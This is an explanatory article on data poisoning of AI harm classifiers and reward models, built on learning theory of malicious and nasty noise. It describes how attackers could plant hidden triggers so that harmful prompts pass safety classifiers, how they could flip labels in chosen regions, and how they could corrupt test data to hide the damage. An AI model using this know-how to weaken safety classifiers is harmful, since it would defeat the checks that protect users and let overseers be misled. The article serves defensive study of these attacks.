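# Malicious-noise learning theory and the poisoning of safety classifiers and reward models

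## Harm classifiers, reward models and how their training data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. It differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past the safeguards of a finished model. The poisoner acts before or during training, and the damage stays in the model for every later user.

Poisoning threatens two kinds of model that AI developers rely on for safety. A harm classifier labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. Both learn from labels or comparisons that are partly supplied by people outside the developer. Since 1985, learning theorists have studied how much corruption a learner can withstand, mainly under the names malicious noise and nasty noise, which differ in what the attacker may change. Statisticians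 have worked on a similar problem in robust statistics. Most of this theory concerns learners far simpler than a language model, so it is unclear how much of it applies to language models.

### What a harm classifier learns from

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a harm classifier. Staff curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two apart. The classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer one from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so anyone who changes the labels can change the policy it infers. A new policy requires retraining the classifier and vetting a new round of data.

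OpenAI's newer safeguard models instead read the policy each time they are used, which reduces the dependence on labels but doesn't end it. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of these models by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments, and it acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better. It also uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its slower reasoning model examines, so the reasoning model never judges anything those classifiers miss.

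Anthropic, Claude's developer, bases its harm classifiers on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on permitted and restricted content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such rules to generate training examples, then fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on them. At each token (a word or fragment of one), their output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold.

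The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), states the learning problem formally. The data are N exchanges between a user and an assistant, each with one label y for the whole exchange, where y = 1 marks harmful content that calls for a refusal. The training objective of Sharma and colleagues uses that label as the target at every token position, so one wrong label on a 500-token answer produces 500 wrong targets.

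The threshold also depends on data. For several of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would flag or refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Corrupt calibration data could therefore change a classifier's behaviour even if its training examples were sound.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model r gives each answer a number, but its training data usually contain no numbers. An annotator, or another AI model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

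P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. This sum depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

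During fitting, each comparison adjusts the scores with a weight equal to the probability that the current model gives to the opposite result. If the model scores A 3 points above B, another record of A beating B has a weight of about 0.05, while a record of B beating A has a weight of about 0.95. Fitting therefore responds most strongly to records that contradict the model's current scores, whether those records are accurate or deliberately false.

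An error in a reward model also spreads further than an error in a classifier, because a second model trained against the reward model's scores shifts towards whatever it overrates.

### Who can reach the data

The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that tracks how open developers are, lists Anthropic's general data sources as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and generation by models. For harm classifiers and reward models, the routes that matter most are paid annotators, users, collected attack prompts and AI-written examples, and each exposes different parts of the training data to corruption.

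A paid annotator who rates a fixed set of answers controls only the labels on those answers, while one who writes prompts or holds free conversations also controls the inputs. The second arrangement is common. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an August 2026 article on a risk report by Anthropic, roughly 50,000 people worked through the company's human feedback platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The vast majority of these workers could converse freely. Outside vendors vetted them, many poorly, and Anthropic judged that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The incident involved access to models without their biological-weapons filters, and Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. The article gives no evidence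 of corrupted labels, but it does show that an attack by an insider is realistic, as most of the theory assumes.

Contractors also supplied part of the harmless data for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues chose not to use real customers' conversations in this pool, which kept users, but not contractors, from contributing to that part of the training set. Text in the pool entered training as harmless, so whoever wrote it in effect also set its label.

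Users can also corrupt training data. Anthropic states in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. Since June 2026, these assessments have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A user in such a system chooses the text, but can corrupt the verdict only by writing text that the assessing model misreads. The verdicts are imperfect even without an attacker. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give users more power, since a developer who turns them into comparisons for a reward model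 lets users supply the labels directly.

Collected attack prompts are unusual training data because the developer invites the hostile input. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in a July 2026 version quoted in ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), provides for regular classifier updates. These use data from monitoring, incident response, red-teaming (attacks by testers on the developer's behalf) and the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company then generates synthetic jailbreaks resembling the ones it has discovered and trains a new classifier on them.

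Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split them by date, and trained a classifier on AI-written variations of the first half. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days longer. False positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thinks was probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology.

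Generating variations on each report multiplies an attacker's influence. If a developer made 50 variations per report (an invented figure), 20 reports would shape 1,000 training examples. The reporter would not fully control those examples, since a model writes them and the developer assigns the label, but counting only the reports would understate outside influence by a factor of 50. The biology result involved no attacker and shows that even attack data collected in good faith can shift the line between harmful and harmless where nobody intended.

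AI-written examples are the safest source in one respect, because no outsider writes them directly. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write queries for each category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless outputs. They used a second model to filter out accidental refusals, then multiplied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. An outsider can reach this process only through the generating model's own training data or through the descriptions of known attacks that the developer gives it. Such an attack is harder to mount, but a fault in the generator can recur in everything it writes. That would break an assumption that much of the theory needs, that corrupted examples are a bounded share of the whole.

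### PAC learning on a single harm score

Measuring how much corruption a learner can tolerate requires a definition of success on clean data. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes it as follows. An unknown rule f from a known class of rules labels every possible input. The learner receives correctly labeled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D and returns a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input from D. A PAC learner keeps this error at or below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is. The δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

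In a very simple harm classifier, each prompt has one harm score between 0 and 1, and the correct rule, unknown to the learner, is that scores of 0.6 and above are harmful. A naive learner sets its threshold at the lowest score labelled "harmful" in its training data. On clean data that threshold never falls below 0.6, so the only mistakes are harmful prompts that score between 0.6 and the threshold. The error exceeds ε only if none of the m training examples falls in the range of scores just above 0.6 that has probability ε. The chance of this is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm) and drops below δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε and δ both at 1%, 461 examples are enough.

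If one harmless prompt with a score of 0.1 is mislabeled "harmful", the naive learner moves its threshold to 0.1 and blocks nearly everything. In their textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani call the assumption of noise-free examples one of the most unjustified in the PAC model. They show that a learner for rules of the form "this feature and that feature" is just as fragile, because a single false label makes it permanently delete conditions.

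Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is more robust because it chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If 1,000 prompts are spread evenly over the scores, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 would fit one false label but contradict about 500 honest ones, so the threshold stays near 0.6. Where there are few honest examples between the two thresholds, however, a few false labels can outnumber them and lower the threshold.

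The number of examples a learner needs also depends on how flexible its rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because a threshold can give any one score either label but cannot call the lower of two scores harmful and the higher one harmless. Linear rules over n numbers have d = n + 1. A linear probe, the kind of low-compute classifier that Cunningham and colleagues run on a language model's internal activations, would therefore have d = 4,001 if it read 4,000 activations. The number of clean examples required grows roughly in proportion to d/ε. For a fully fine-tuned language model, d is so large that this formula gives no guarantee at any realistic sample size, yet such classifiers work. Bounds that involve d are therefore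 informative for probes and other small models, but much less so for large ones.

The theory's assumption of a fixed distribution D is also a poor fit. Constitutional Classifiers learn largely from synthetic text and then face real traffic, some of it from people looking for inputs unlike the training data. A low PAC error therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on real traffic, even if no one has poisoned the training data.

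### A running example and four aims

In this example, a harm classifier has 100,000 training examples, and 2% of them (2,000) are boundary cases, meaning inputs close to the line between harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates the company's own line with college chemistry homework on one side and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals on the other, and suggests that targeted examples could teach a classifier exactly where the line runs. A student's question about a reaction that also has a use in weapons would be a boundary case. The 100,000 is somewhat above the tens of thousands that OpenAI mentions, and the 2% is an assumption. The attacker controls a share η of the examples, so η = 1% means 1,000 of them. The region mass p, which is the probability that a clean input is a boundary case, is 0.02.

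The overall error is then 0.98 times the error on clear cases plus 0.02 times the error on boundary cases. If the classifier errs on 0.5% of clear cases and 10% of boundary cases, its overall error is 0.69%. If it instead errs on every boundary case, its overall error is 2.49%. Both versions meet a target of ε = 3%, though the second is useless on the cases that are hard to judge. A random test set of 1,000 clean inputs would contain only about 20 boundary cases.

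What counts as a successful attack therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

| Aim | Harm classifier | Reward model | Overall error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | More mistakes on inputs of every kind | Scores track quality less well everywhere | Rises |
| Failure on one kind of input | Mistakes on most boundary cases | Wrong order for close answers on one topic | Rises by at most p, here 2 percentage points |
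| Failure on one known input | One particular prompt gets the wrong label | One particular answer gets too high a score | Practically unchanged |
| Hidden trigger | Harmful prompts pass if they contain a chosen mark | Answers with the mark score high | Practically unchanged |

General degradation can do harm even when it is small. The first Constitutional Classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues list that rate among the things that limited the classifiers' practical use. The successor system reduced it to 0.05%. An attacker who raised refusals by a third of a percentage point would have undone much of that improvement without letting any harmful answers through.

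An attacker who targets one known input must choose it before training and can later submit it unchanged. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, during training can later add it to any prompt. This attack barely affects PAC error, because clean inputs drawn from D almost never contain the trigger. Red-teaming may also miss it. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours searching for prompts that defeat the finished Constitutional Classifiers++ system, but such a search finds a planted trigger only if someone happens to type it.

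## Models of adversarial noise: what the attacker may change

How well an attacker can achieve any of these aims depends on which records they can reach, whether they can change inputs or only labels, and how much of the dataset they see before making changes. Learning theorists formalize these powers as noise models. Every proof that a learner withstands corruption assumes one of these models, and it may provide no guarantee against an attacker with more power than the model allows.

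A dataset of five prompts, with harm scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, makes the models easy to compare. The correct threshold is 0.6, as in the earlier example, so the first three prompts are harmless and the last two harmful. The attacker wants prompts that score around 0.7 to pass, and η is 20%, or one record in five on average. The learner uses ERM, which on clean data puts the threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

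### Random label noise

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) defined the mildest model. The data source draws an input from the distribution D and, independently for each example, reports the wrong label with probability η. The inputs are unchanged. The paper illustrates this with a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from luggage searches, a few of which miss a hidden stash. The model suits data whose examples are selected reliably but labeled unreliably. The noise rate must stay below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

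In the toy dataset, each label flips with 20% probability. If only the label at 0.1 flips, the correct labels outweigh it and ERM keeps its threshold. A flip at 0.7 would move the threshold up to between 0.7 and 0.9, but that label is no more likely to flip than any other.

### Label-only noise

A label-only attacker can read the inputs but may change only the labels. This model has two versions. Under malicious classification noise, each record is selected independently with probability η, and the attacker may set the labels of the selected records. Under nasty classification noise, the attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which fraction η of the labels to change.

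The attacker controls the 0.7 record only one time in five when the coin decides, but flips its label every time when free to choose the record. A threshold of 0.8 then fits all five labels, so the data show no sign of the change.

Agnostic noise is a closely related model, common in the literature, in which no rule in the learner's class fits the labels perfectly and the learner has to come close to the best one. One can picture an attacker who chooses which labels will be wrong before anyone draws the sample. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) proves that agnostic noise and nasty classification noise are equivalent for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data.

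### Malicious noise and Huber contamination

Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning. The attacker again controls each record independently with probability η, but may now replace the whole record with any input and any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assume an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but cannot foresee later honest records. They add that their results also hold without this last restriction, against an attacker who alters a fixed share of the finished sample. This stronger model covers "error bursts", in which faulty equipment garbles many records in a row.

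Suppose the coin flip lets the attacker replace the record at 0.1. The attacker substitutes a second prompt at 0.7, labelled harmless. The honest 0.7 record is still there, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 now each fail to match one label. This forces a tie, but it also leaves a visible trace because the two records at 0.7 have contradictory labels.

Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is nearly the same model as malicious noise, but its attacker is less informed. The attacker fixes a distribution O of false records in advance, and the learner then draws every record from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηO. The attacker could decide that every false record will be a prompt at 0.7 labelled harmless, but could not react if the honest sample contained several harmful prompts there. A malicious attacker can imitate this by drawing from O whenever the coin lets it supply a record, so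 malicious noise is at least as hard to withstand.

A malicious attacker has the advantage of seeing the sample before corrupting it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if the learner collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it, because the attacker cannot know which records the learner will use. In their example, a method for selecting relevant features succeeds when the attacker does not see the sample first but often fails when the attacker does, and random subsampling would prevent those failures.

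### Nasty noise

In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) gave the attacker the most power. The attacker reads a full clean dataset of n records drawn from D, chooses which to corrupt, and replaces those with anything. In the standard definition, the number of corrupted records follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η. For 100,000 records and η = 1%, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 30.

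Replacing a record means deleting one and adding another, and a malicious attacker cannot delete records. In the toy dataset, a nasty attacker deletes the honest record at 0.7 and adds a prompt at 0.85 labelled harmless. Thresholds between 0.85 and 0.9 then fit every record, so prompts that score from 0.6 to 0.85 pass. If the attacker had only flipped the label at 0.7, prompts would have been guaranteed to pass only up to 0.7.

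Nasty noise includes all the other models as special cases, but the others cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Nasty classification noise lets the attacker choose which records to corrupt but not introduce new inputs, while malicious noise allows new inputs but does not let the attacker choose the records.

### Why learners survive chance better than choice

Suppose a rule errs on a share e of clean inputs. Under random noise it disagrees with a training label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Together these come to

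η + e(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has e = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees with more of them. Random noise therefore does not change the rules' ranking, and ERM still finds a good rule if it has enough data.

Noise reduces the correct rule's lead over other rules. At a noise rate of 40%, a rule with 3% error disagrees with 40.6% of the labels, against 40% for the correct rule, so telling them apart takes a lot of data. For N candidate rules, Angluin and Laird showed that 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples are enough, where η is the highest noise rate the learner has to allow for. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 3% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 28,000 examples at η = 1% and about 680,000 at η = 40%.

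An attacker can overturn the honest majority at one score by concentrating the errors there. If the toy dataset is enlarged to 1,000 records at each of the five scores, η = 20% corresponds to 1,000 bad records under each kind of noise. Random noise mislabels about 200 records at each score, leaving an honest majority of about 800. A label-only attacker who can choose any records flips all 1,000 labels at 0.7. A malicious attacker receives about 200 records from each score but can rewrite all 1,000 as prompts labelled harmless at 0.7, where they outnumber the roughly 800 honest records that remain.

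An attacker who can neither choose which records to corrupt nor rewrite the inputs can do little damage. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents Robert Sloan's theorem that ERM tolerates malicious classification noise at any rate below one half, with no more examples than random noise requires. The proof starts with random noise, which flips the label of every randomly selected record. With enough examples, the correct rule very probably disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. A malicious attacker may leave some of the selected labels right. Each label left right removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from a bad rule, so the correct rule's lead cannot shrink.

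If the attacker may choose which labels to flip, the guarantee no longer holds. In an example from Diochnos, the attacker picks a region that holds slightly more than a share ε of the inputs and flips slightly more than half of the labels in it. This makes ERM accept a rule with an error of at least ε, although the attacker has changed little more than ε/2 of all labels. For ε = 3%, flipping about 1.5% of the labels is enough, whereas random errors in 40% of them are not. The example relies on rules that decide each group of inputs separately, so a less flexible class of rules may tolerate more flipped labels. Rewriting inputs is dangerous for nearly every class, because Kearns and Li proved that no learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more.

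### Which attacker fits which model

| Model | Who picks the records | What may change | Closest real contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | The label, always to the wrong one | Careless annotator |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | The label, as the attacker likes | Bribed annotator with randomly assigned items |
| Nasty classification noise | Attacker | The label, as the attacker likes | Bribed annotator who picks the items |
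| Huber contamination | Chance | The whole record, by a plan fixed in advance | User who submits examples without seeing other data |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The whole record | User who submits examples and adapts to what is already there |
| Nasty noise | Attacker | The whole record | Insider who picks which records to alter |

The match is only approximate in every row. Careless annotators make more mistakes on hard inputs than on easy ones. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input x its own error rate η(x), which must stay below one half. This describes tired people reasonably well, but possibly not automatic labelling. Diochnos points out that labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half of the time on some kinds of input. Collecting more labels for those inputs only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Developers who use one model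 to label data for another run this risk even without an attacker.

How much harm a bribed annotator can do depends mostly on how the developer assigns the work. If the annotator labels a random 10% of the items, Sloan's theorem applies, and the annotator cannot change about 90% of the labels on every kind of input. If the same person is the chemistry specialist and labels all the chemistry prompts, the 10% may cover an entire region. Random assignment is therefore an easy precaution backed by a proof, at least for ERM and a class of rules that contains the correct one. It does not protect against annotators who also write the prompts, and these annotators, like users, fall under malicious noise.

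A user usually adds records rather than replacing existing ones. To reach η = 1% alongside 100,000 honest records, a user has to submit about 1,010. Unlike in the malicious-noise model, no random draw limits how many records the user submits, so η depends on how many the developer accepts. In other respects, the model overstates what a user can do. Few users know the learner's internal state, and where the developer assigns the labels, the user controls only the text. Theorists call this weaker attack clean-label noise, in which the attacker chooses the input but its label must be correct.

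Data augmentation, such as the AI-written variations on attack reports described earlier, is harder to fit to the noise models. In an invented example, 100,000 records include 1,000 reports from outsiders, and a single attacker wrote 100 of those, or 0.1% of all records. If the developer replaces each report with 50 variations and leaves the other records alone, the dataset grows to 149,000 records, of which 5,000, or 3.4%, come from the attacker. Using η = 0.1% in a theorem would then give a guarantee that is far too strong. The variations also come in groups of 50, whereas malicious noise assumes that chance decides separately for each record whether the attacker controls it. Nasty noise with a fixed budget handles the groups better because it allows any arrangement of bad records, provided that η is the share after augmentation. Even then, the theorems require the honest records to be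 independent draws from D, and the honest variations are not.

Many insiders have less power than a nasty-noise attacker. A data vendor, for instance, sees only its own batch. Nasty noise can also describe outsiders who gain the power of deletion, such as users whose complaints cause a developer to delete honest records.

### Outsiders who add and insiders who replace

Many defences are proved to work only against malicious noise, so it matters how much an insider gains from deleting examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question. With unlimited computing time, the gain is small. A learner that tries every rule in the class reaches an error proportional to η under both models, but the best constants differ. For rules that always give the same answer to the same input, the best error is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise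 and 2η under nasty noise. The randomised rules in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) reach about 1.5η under nasty noise. The interesting differences concern efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

If the learner has to succeed on every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Any efficient learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one for nasty noise at the same noise rate η, with an error of at most 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η). For ε = 3% and η = 1%, the error bound rises from 3% to about 4%.

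The proof deals with deletion first. Deleting a share η of the honest data has the same effect as drawing the data from a slightly different distribution. The learner works on every distribution, so it works on that one, and it already tolerates the kind of corruption the attacker adds. On the original distribution, the learner may be wrong about everything the attacker deleted, which accounts for the extra η. The proof then uses random subsampling to handle the insider's view of the whole dataset, as for Huber contamination.

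The conversion requires far too many examples to be practical. The number grows with n⁴, where n is the number the original learner needed, and for n = 1,000 that factor alone is a trillion.

Developers often train several models and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this procedure can fail against a nasty attacker, who sees the training and held-out data together and can coordinate changes to both. In their proof, they instead shuffle the data, train one rule on each of many parts, and answer each new input with a rule picked at random. A good score on held-out data therefore gives little assurance against an insider who could have altered that data too.

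Nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise when the learner only has to succeed on one fixed distribution. For any factor r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

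Every rule in this class has a secret key. On some inputs, the labels encode the key, with many inputs repeating each bit. On the others, the labels depend on the key but look random to anyone without it, so an efficient learner has to recover the key. An outsider who wants to hide a bit can only add the opposite label next to the honest one. The learner notices the conflict and treats the bit as erased, as with the contradictory pair at 0.7. It then uses an error-correcting code to narrow the key down to a short list and tests each candidate on the remaining labels. An insider replaces the honest record, which leaves no conflict. Because the encoded keys are mostly zeros, the insider can make them all look alike by flipping only the few ones in each.

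Here the outsider's contradictory examples reveal the attack, but some learners make no use of them. Blanc, Huang and colleagues say that a learner ignores contradictory examples if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. For such learners, the gap shrinks to a factor of two, even on a fixed distribution. If one of them withstands malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. An outsider can match an insider's replacement of record a with record b by adding two records: a copy of a with the opposite label, which cancels a, and b. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no general conversion can do better than a factor of two.

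ERM belongs to this group if it breaks ties consistently. Every rule disagrees with one record in a contradictory pair, so the pair adds one disagreement to every rule's count and the ranking stays the same. Harm classifiers trained in the usual way, by making the recorded labels as probable as possible, do not belong to the group, because a contradictory pair pulls their predicted probability of harm towards 50%. A developer could delete such pairs before training, but would have to prove the malicious-noise guarantee again for the altered procedure, because an outsider could then get honest records deleted by submitting copies with the opposite label. An outsider can also easily avoid exact pairs in text by paraphrasing, since a paraphrase counts as a different input.

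A developer with a defence proved against outsiders therefore has to check what the proof assumes. If the proof holds for every distribution, some efficient learner also withstands insiders at the same noise rate, though not necessarily the learner the developer is running. If it assumes a particular distribution and the learner ignores contradictory pairs, tolerating 4% noise from outsiders implies tolerating just under 2% from insiders, again after converting the learner. If it assumes a particular distribution and the learner uses contradictory pairs, the proof doesn't guarantee any tolerance of insiders, however low the noise rate.

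That last case may be rarer in practice than the theorem suggests. Blanc, Huang and colleagues built their class for the purpose, and they leave open whether any natural class behaves the same way. One encouraging example concerns linear rules, which include the probes some harm classifiers use. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) extends a guarantee for these rules from malicious to nasty noise, and the tolerable noise rate depends on the features of the data in the same way, apart from constant factors.

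## The error no learner can avoid at a given rate of corruption

Even with unlimited data and computing time, no learner can guarantee an error much below the corruption rate. Kearns and Li proved that, under malicious noise, a learner can guarantee an error of ε only if the corruption rate is below ε/(1 + ε), which is about 2.91% for ε = 3%. Their proof uses the method of induced distributions, which finds two rules and an attacker such that the learner receives the same data whichever rule is correct.

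### Two rules that produce the same data

The original proof uses four inputs and gives the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a shorter version, with one source and two inputs, that is easy to restate in terms of harm scores.

Suppose the correct threshold is either 0.6 or 0.8, and clean data contain only two prompts. One scores 0.9, is harmful under both thresholds, and appears with probability 1 − ε. The other scores 0.7, is harmful only if the threshold is 0.6, and appears with probability ε. The learner needs an error strictly below ε, so it has to classify both prompts correctly.

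Whenever chance hands the attacker a record, the attacker submits the 0.7 prompt with the wrong label. The learner then receives three kinds of record:

- the 0.9 prompt, labelled harmful, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- the 0.7 prompt with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- the 0.7 prompt with the wrong label, with probability η.

The attacker wants the last two to be equally common:

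(1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε)

At this rate, half of the 0.7 records are labeled "harmful" and half "harmless", whichever threshold is correct. A learner that chooses 0.6 with 99% probability when 0.6 is correct will therefore do so just as often when 0.8 is correct. No learner can succeed more than half of the time in both cases. An attacker who controls more than ε/(1 + ε) of the records can produce the same tie by submitting honest records for the excess.

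More data does not help, because the labels on the 0.7 prompt stay evenly split. With ε = 3%, there are about 2,913 of each kind in 100,000 records and about 2.9 million of each in 100 million. More computing does not help either, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. The theorem covers every class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, and any useful classifier belongs to such a class.

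The attack also needs less power than malicious noise allows. The attacker follows a plan fixed in advance and never looks at the other records or the learner's state, so the same limit holds under Huber contamination. The attack raises the 0.7 prompt's share of the data from 3% to 5.8%. A developer who knew its true frequency could tell that someone had tampered with the data, but not which labels were false.

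A learner that sees only one kind of example, such as a detector trained only on reported attacks, can tolerate much less corruption. Suppose 3% of the harmful data is spread evenly over 98 rare prompts, and a 99th prompt is harmless, so it never appears among the harmful examples in clean data. An attacker who controls about 0.03% of those examples can make it appear as often as each of the other 98, and the learner then cannot tell which of the 99 is harmless. Kearns and Li's theorem for this case implies that, at this rate of corruption, no such learner whose class of rules has a VC dimension of at least 99 can keep its error below 3% on both harmful and harmless inputs with 99% confidence. In a dataset of 100,000 harmful examples, about 31 false ones are enough. Adding harmless examples to the training set therefore helps defend against poisoning as well as reduce false positives.

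### What minimising disagreements achieves

With enough data, ERM reaches the limit. A rule with error e contradicts a share e of the honest records, and honest records make up 1 − η of the data, so it disagrees with at least (1 − η)e of all labels. The correct rule disagrees only with false records, which are at most a share η. ERM chooses a rule with no more disagreements than the correct one, so

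(1 − η)e ≤ η, which gives e ≤ η/(1 − η)

This is the limit from the proof, solved for the error instead of the corruption rate. At η = 1%, ERM can guarantee an error of about 1.01%, and no rule that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can guarantee less.

Kearns and Li proved that when the noise rate η is below ε/4, the learner can accept any rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of the sample and does not have to find the exact minimum. On average, the correct rule disagrees with fewer than ε/4 of the labels, and any rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with at least 3ε/4. A cut-off at ε/2 separates them once the sample is large enough for these averages to be reliable. For N candidate rules, (24/ε) × ln(2N/δ) examples of each kind are enough. With 1,000 rules, ε = 3% and δ = 1%, that is about 9,800 harmful and 9,800 harmless examples.

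In the running example, an attacker's 1% share of the records is above ε/4 (0.75%) but well below 2.91%. The learner can still succeed, but it has to get closer to the true minimum.

### The cost of data near the limit

The learner needs more data as η approaches ε/(1 + ε). In the two-prompt example with ε = 3% and 100,000 records, an attacker at η = 2.8% leaves the 0.7 prompt with about 2,916 correct labels and 2,800 false ones. The correct labels lead by about 116, and the standard deviation of that lead is about 76. At η = 2.9%, the lead shrinks to about 13 while the standard deviation stays about the same, so the learner is almost guessing.

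With m examples, the lead is proportional to mΔ and the chance variation to √(mε), so the lead stands out only when m is well above ε/Δ². A class with VC dimension d can have many such disputes at once, which adds a term that depends on d. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the resulting lower bound on the sample size for deterministic rules, of order d/Δ + ε/Δ².

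Near the limit, ERM needs more examples than the general lower bound, at least on the order of dε/Δ². For the linear probe with d = 4,001 and ε = 3%, raising η from 2.8% to 2.9% multiplies the general lower bound by about 9 and the requirement for ERM by about 80. For some classes, other learners come close to the general lower bound, so the extra examples ERM needs can sometimes be avoided. A developer who expects corruption near the limit would still do better to reduce it than to collect more data from the same sources.

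### Attackers who choose which records to corrupt

Bshouty and colleagues showed that when the attacker can choose the records, the best error that a deterministic rule can guarantee roughly doubles, to 2η. The attacker flips about half of the labels in one region, as in the earlier attack on ERM, but here the region is the 0.7 prompt alone, which has probability 2η. The labels on this prompt are then tied, so whichever answer a deterministic learner gives there may be wrong, resulting in an error of 2η.

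Each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one, so it counts twice. The nasty attacker in this example changes only labels, so the 2η bound also holds for an attacker who can only flip labels but chooses which ones.

ERM also matches this bound. Its rule disagrees with at most a share η of the records in the corrupted dataset, which differs from the clean one in at most a share η of the records. The rule therefore disagrees with at most a share 2η of the records in the clean dataset.

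The attacker can hide this damage by also flipping half of the labels on the 0.7 prompt in the test data. The correct rule and the wrong one then both have a measured error of η. At η = 1%, the developer measures 1% for either rule, although the true error is 0% for the correct rule and 2% for the wrong one.

### Rules that answer at random

A randomised rule can give different answers to the same prompt, so its error is the probability of a wrong answer over both the draw of the prompt and the rule's own coin flips. In the two-prompt example, it can answer the 0.7 prompt by flipping a fair coin. Its error is then ε/2 under either threshold, while a deterministic rule could have an error of ε.

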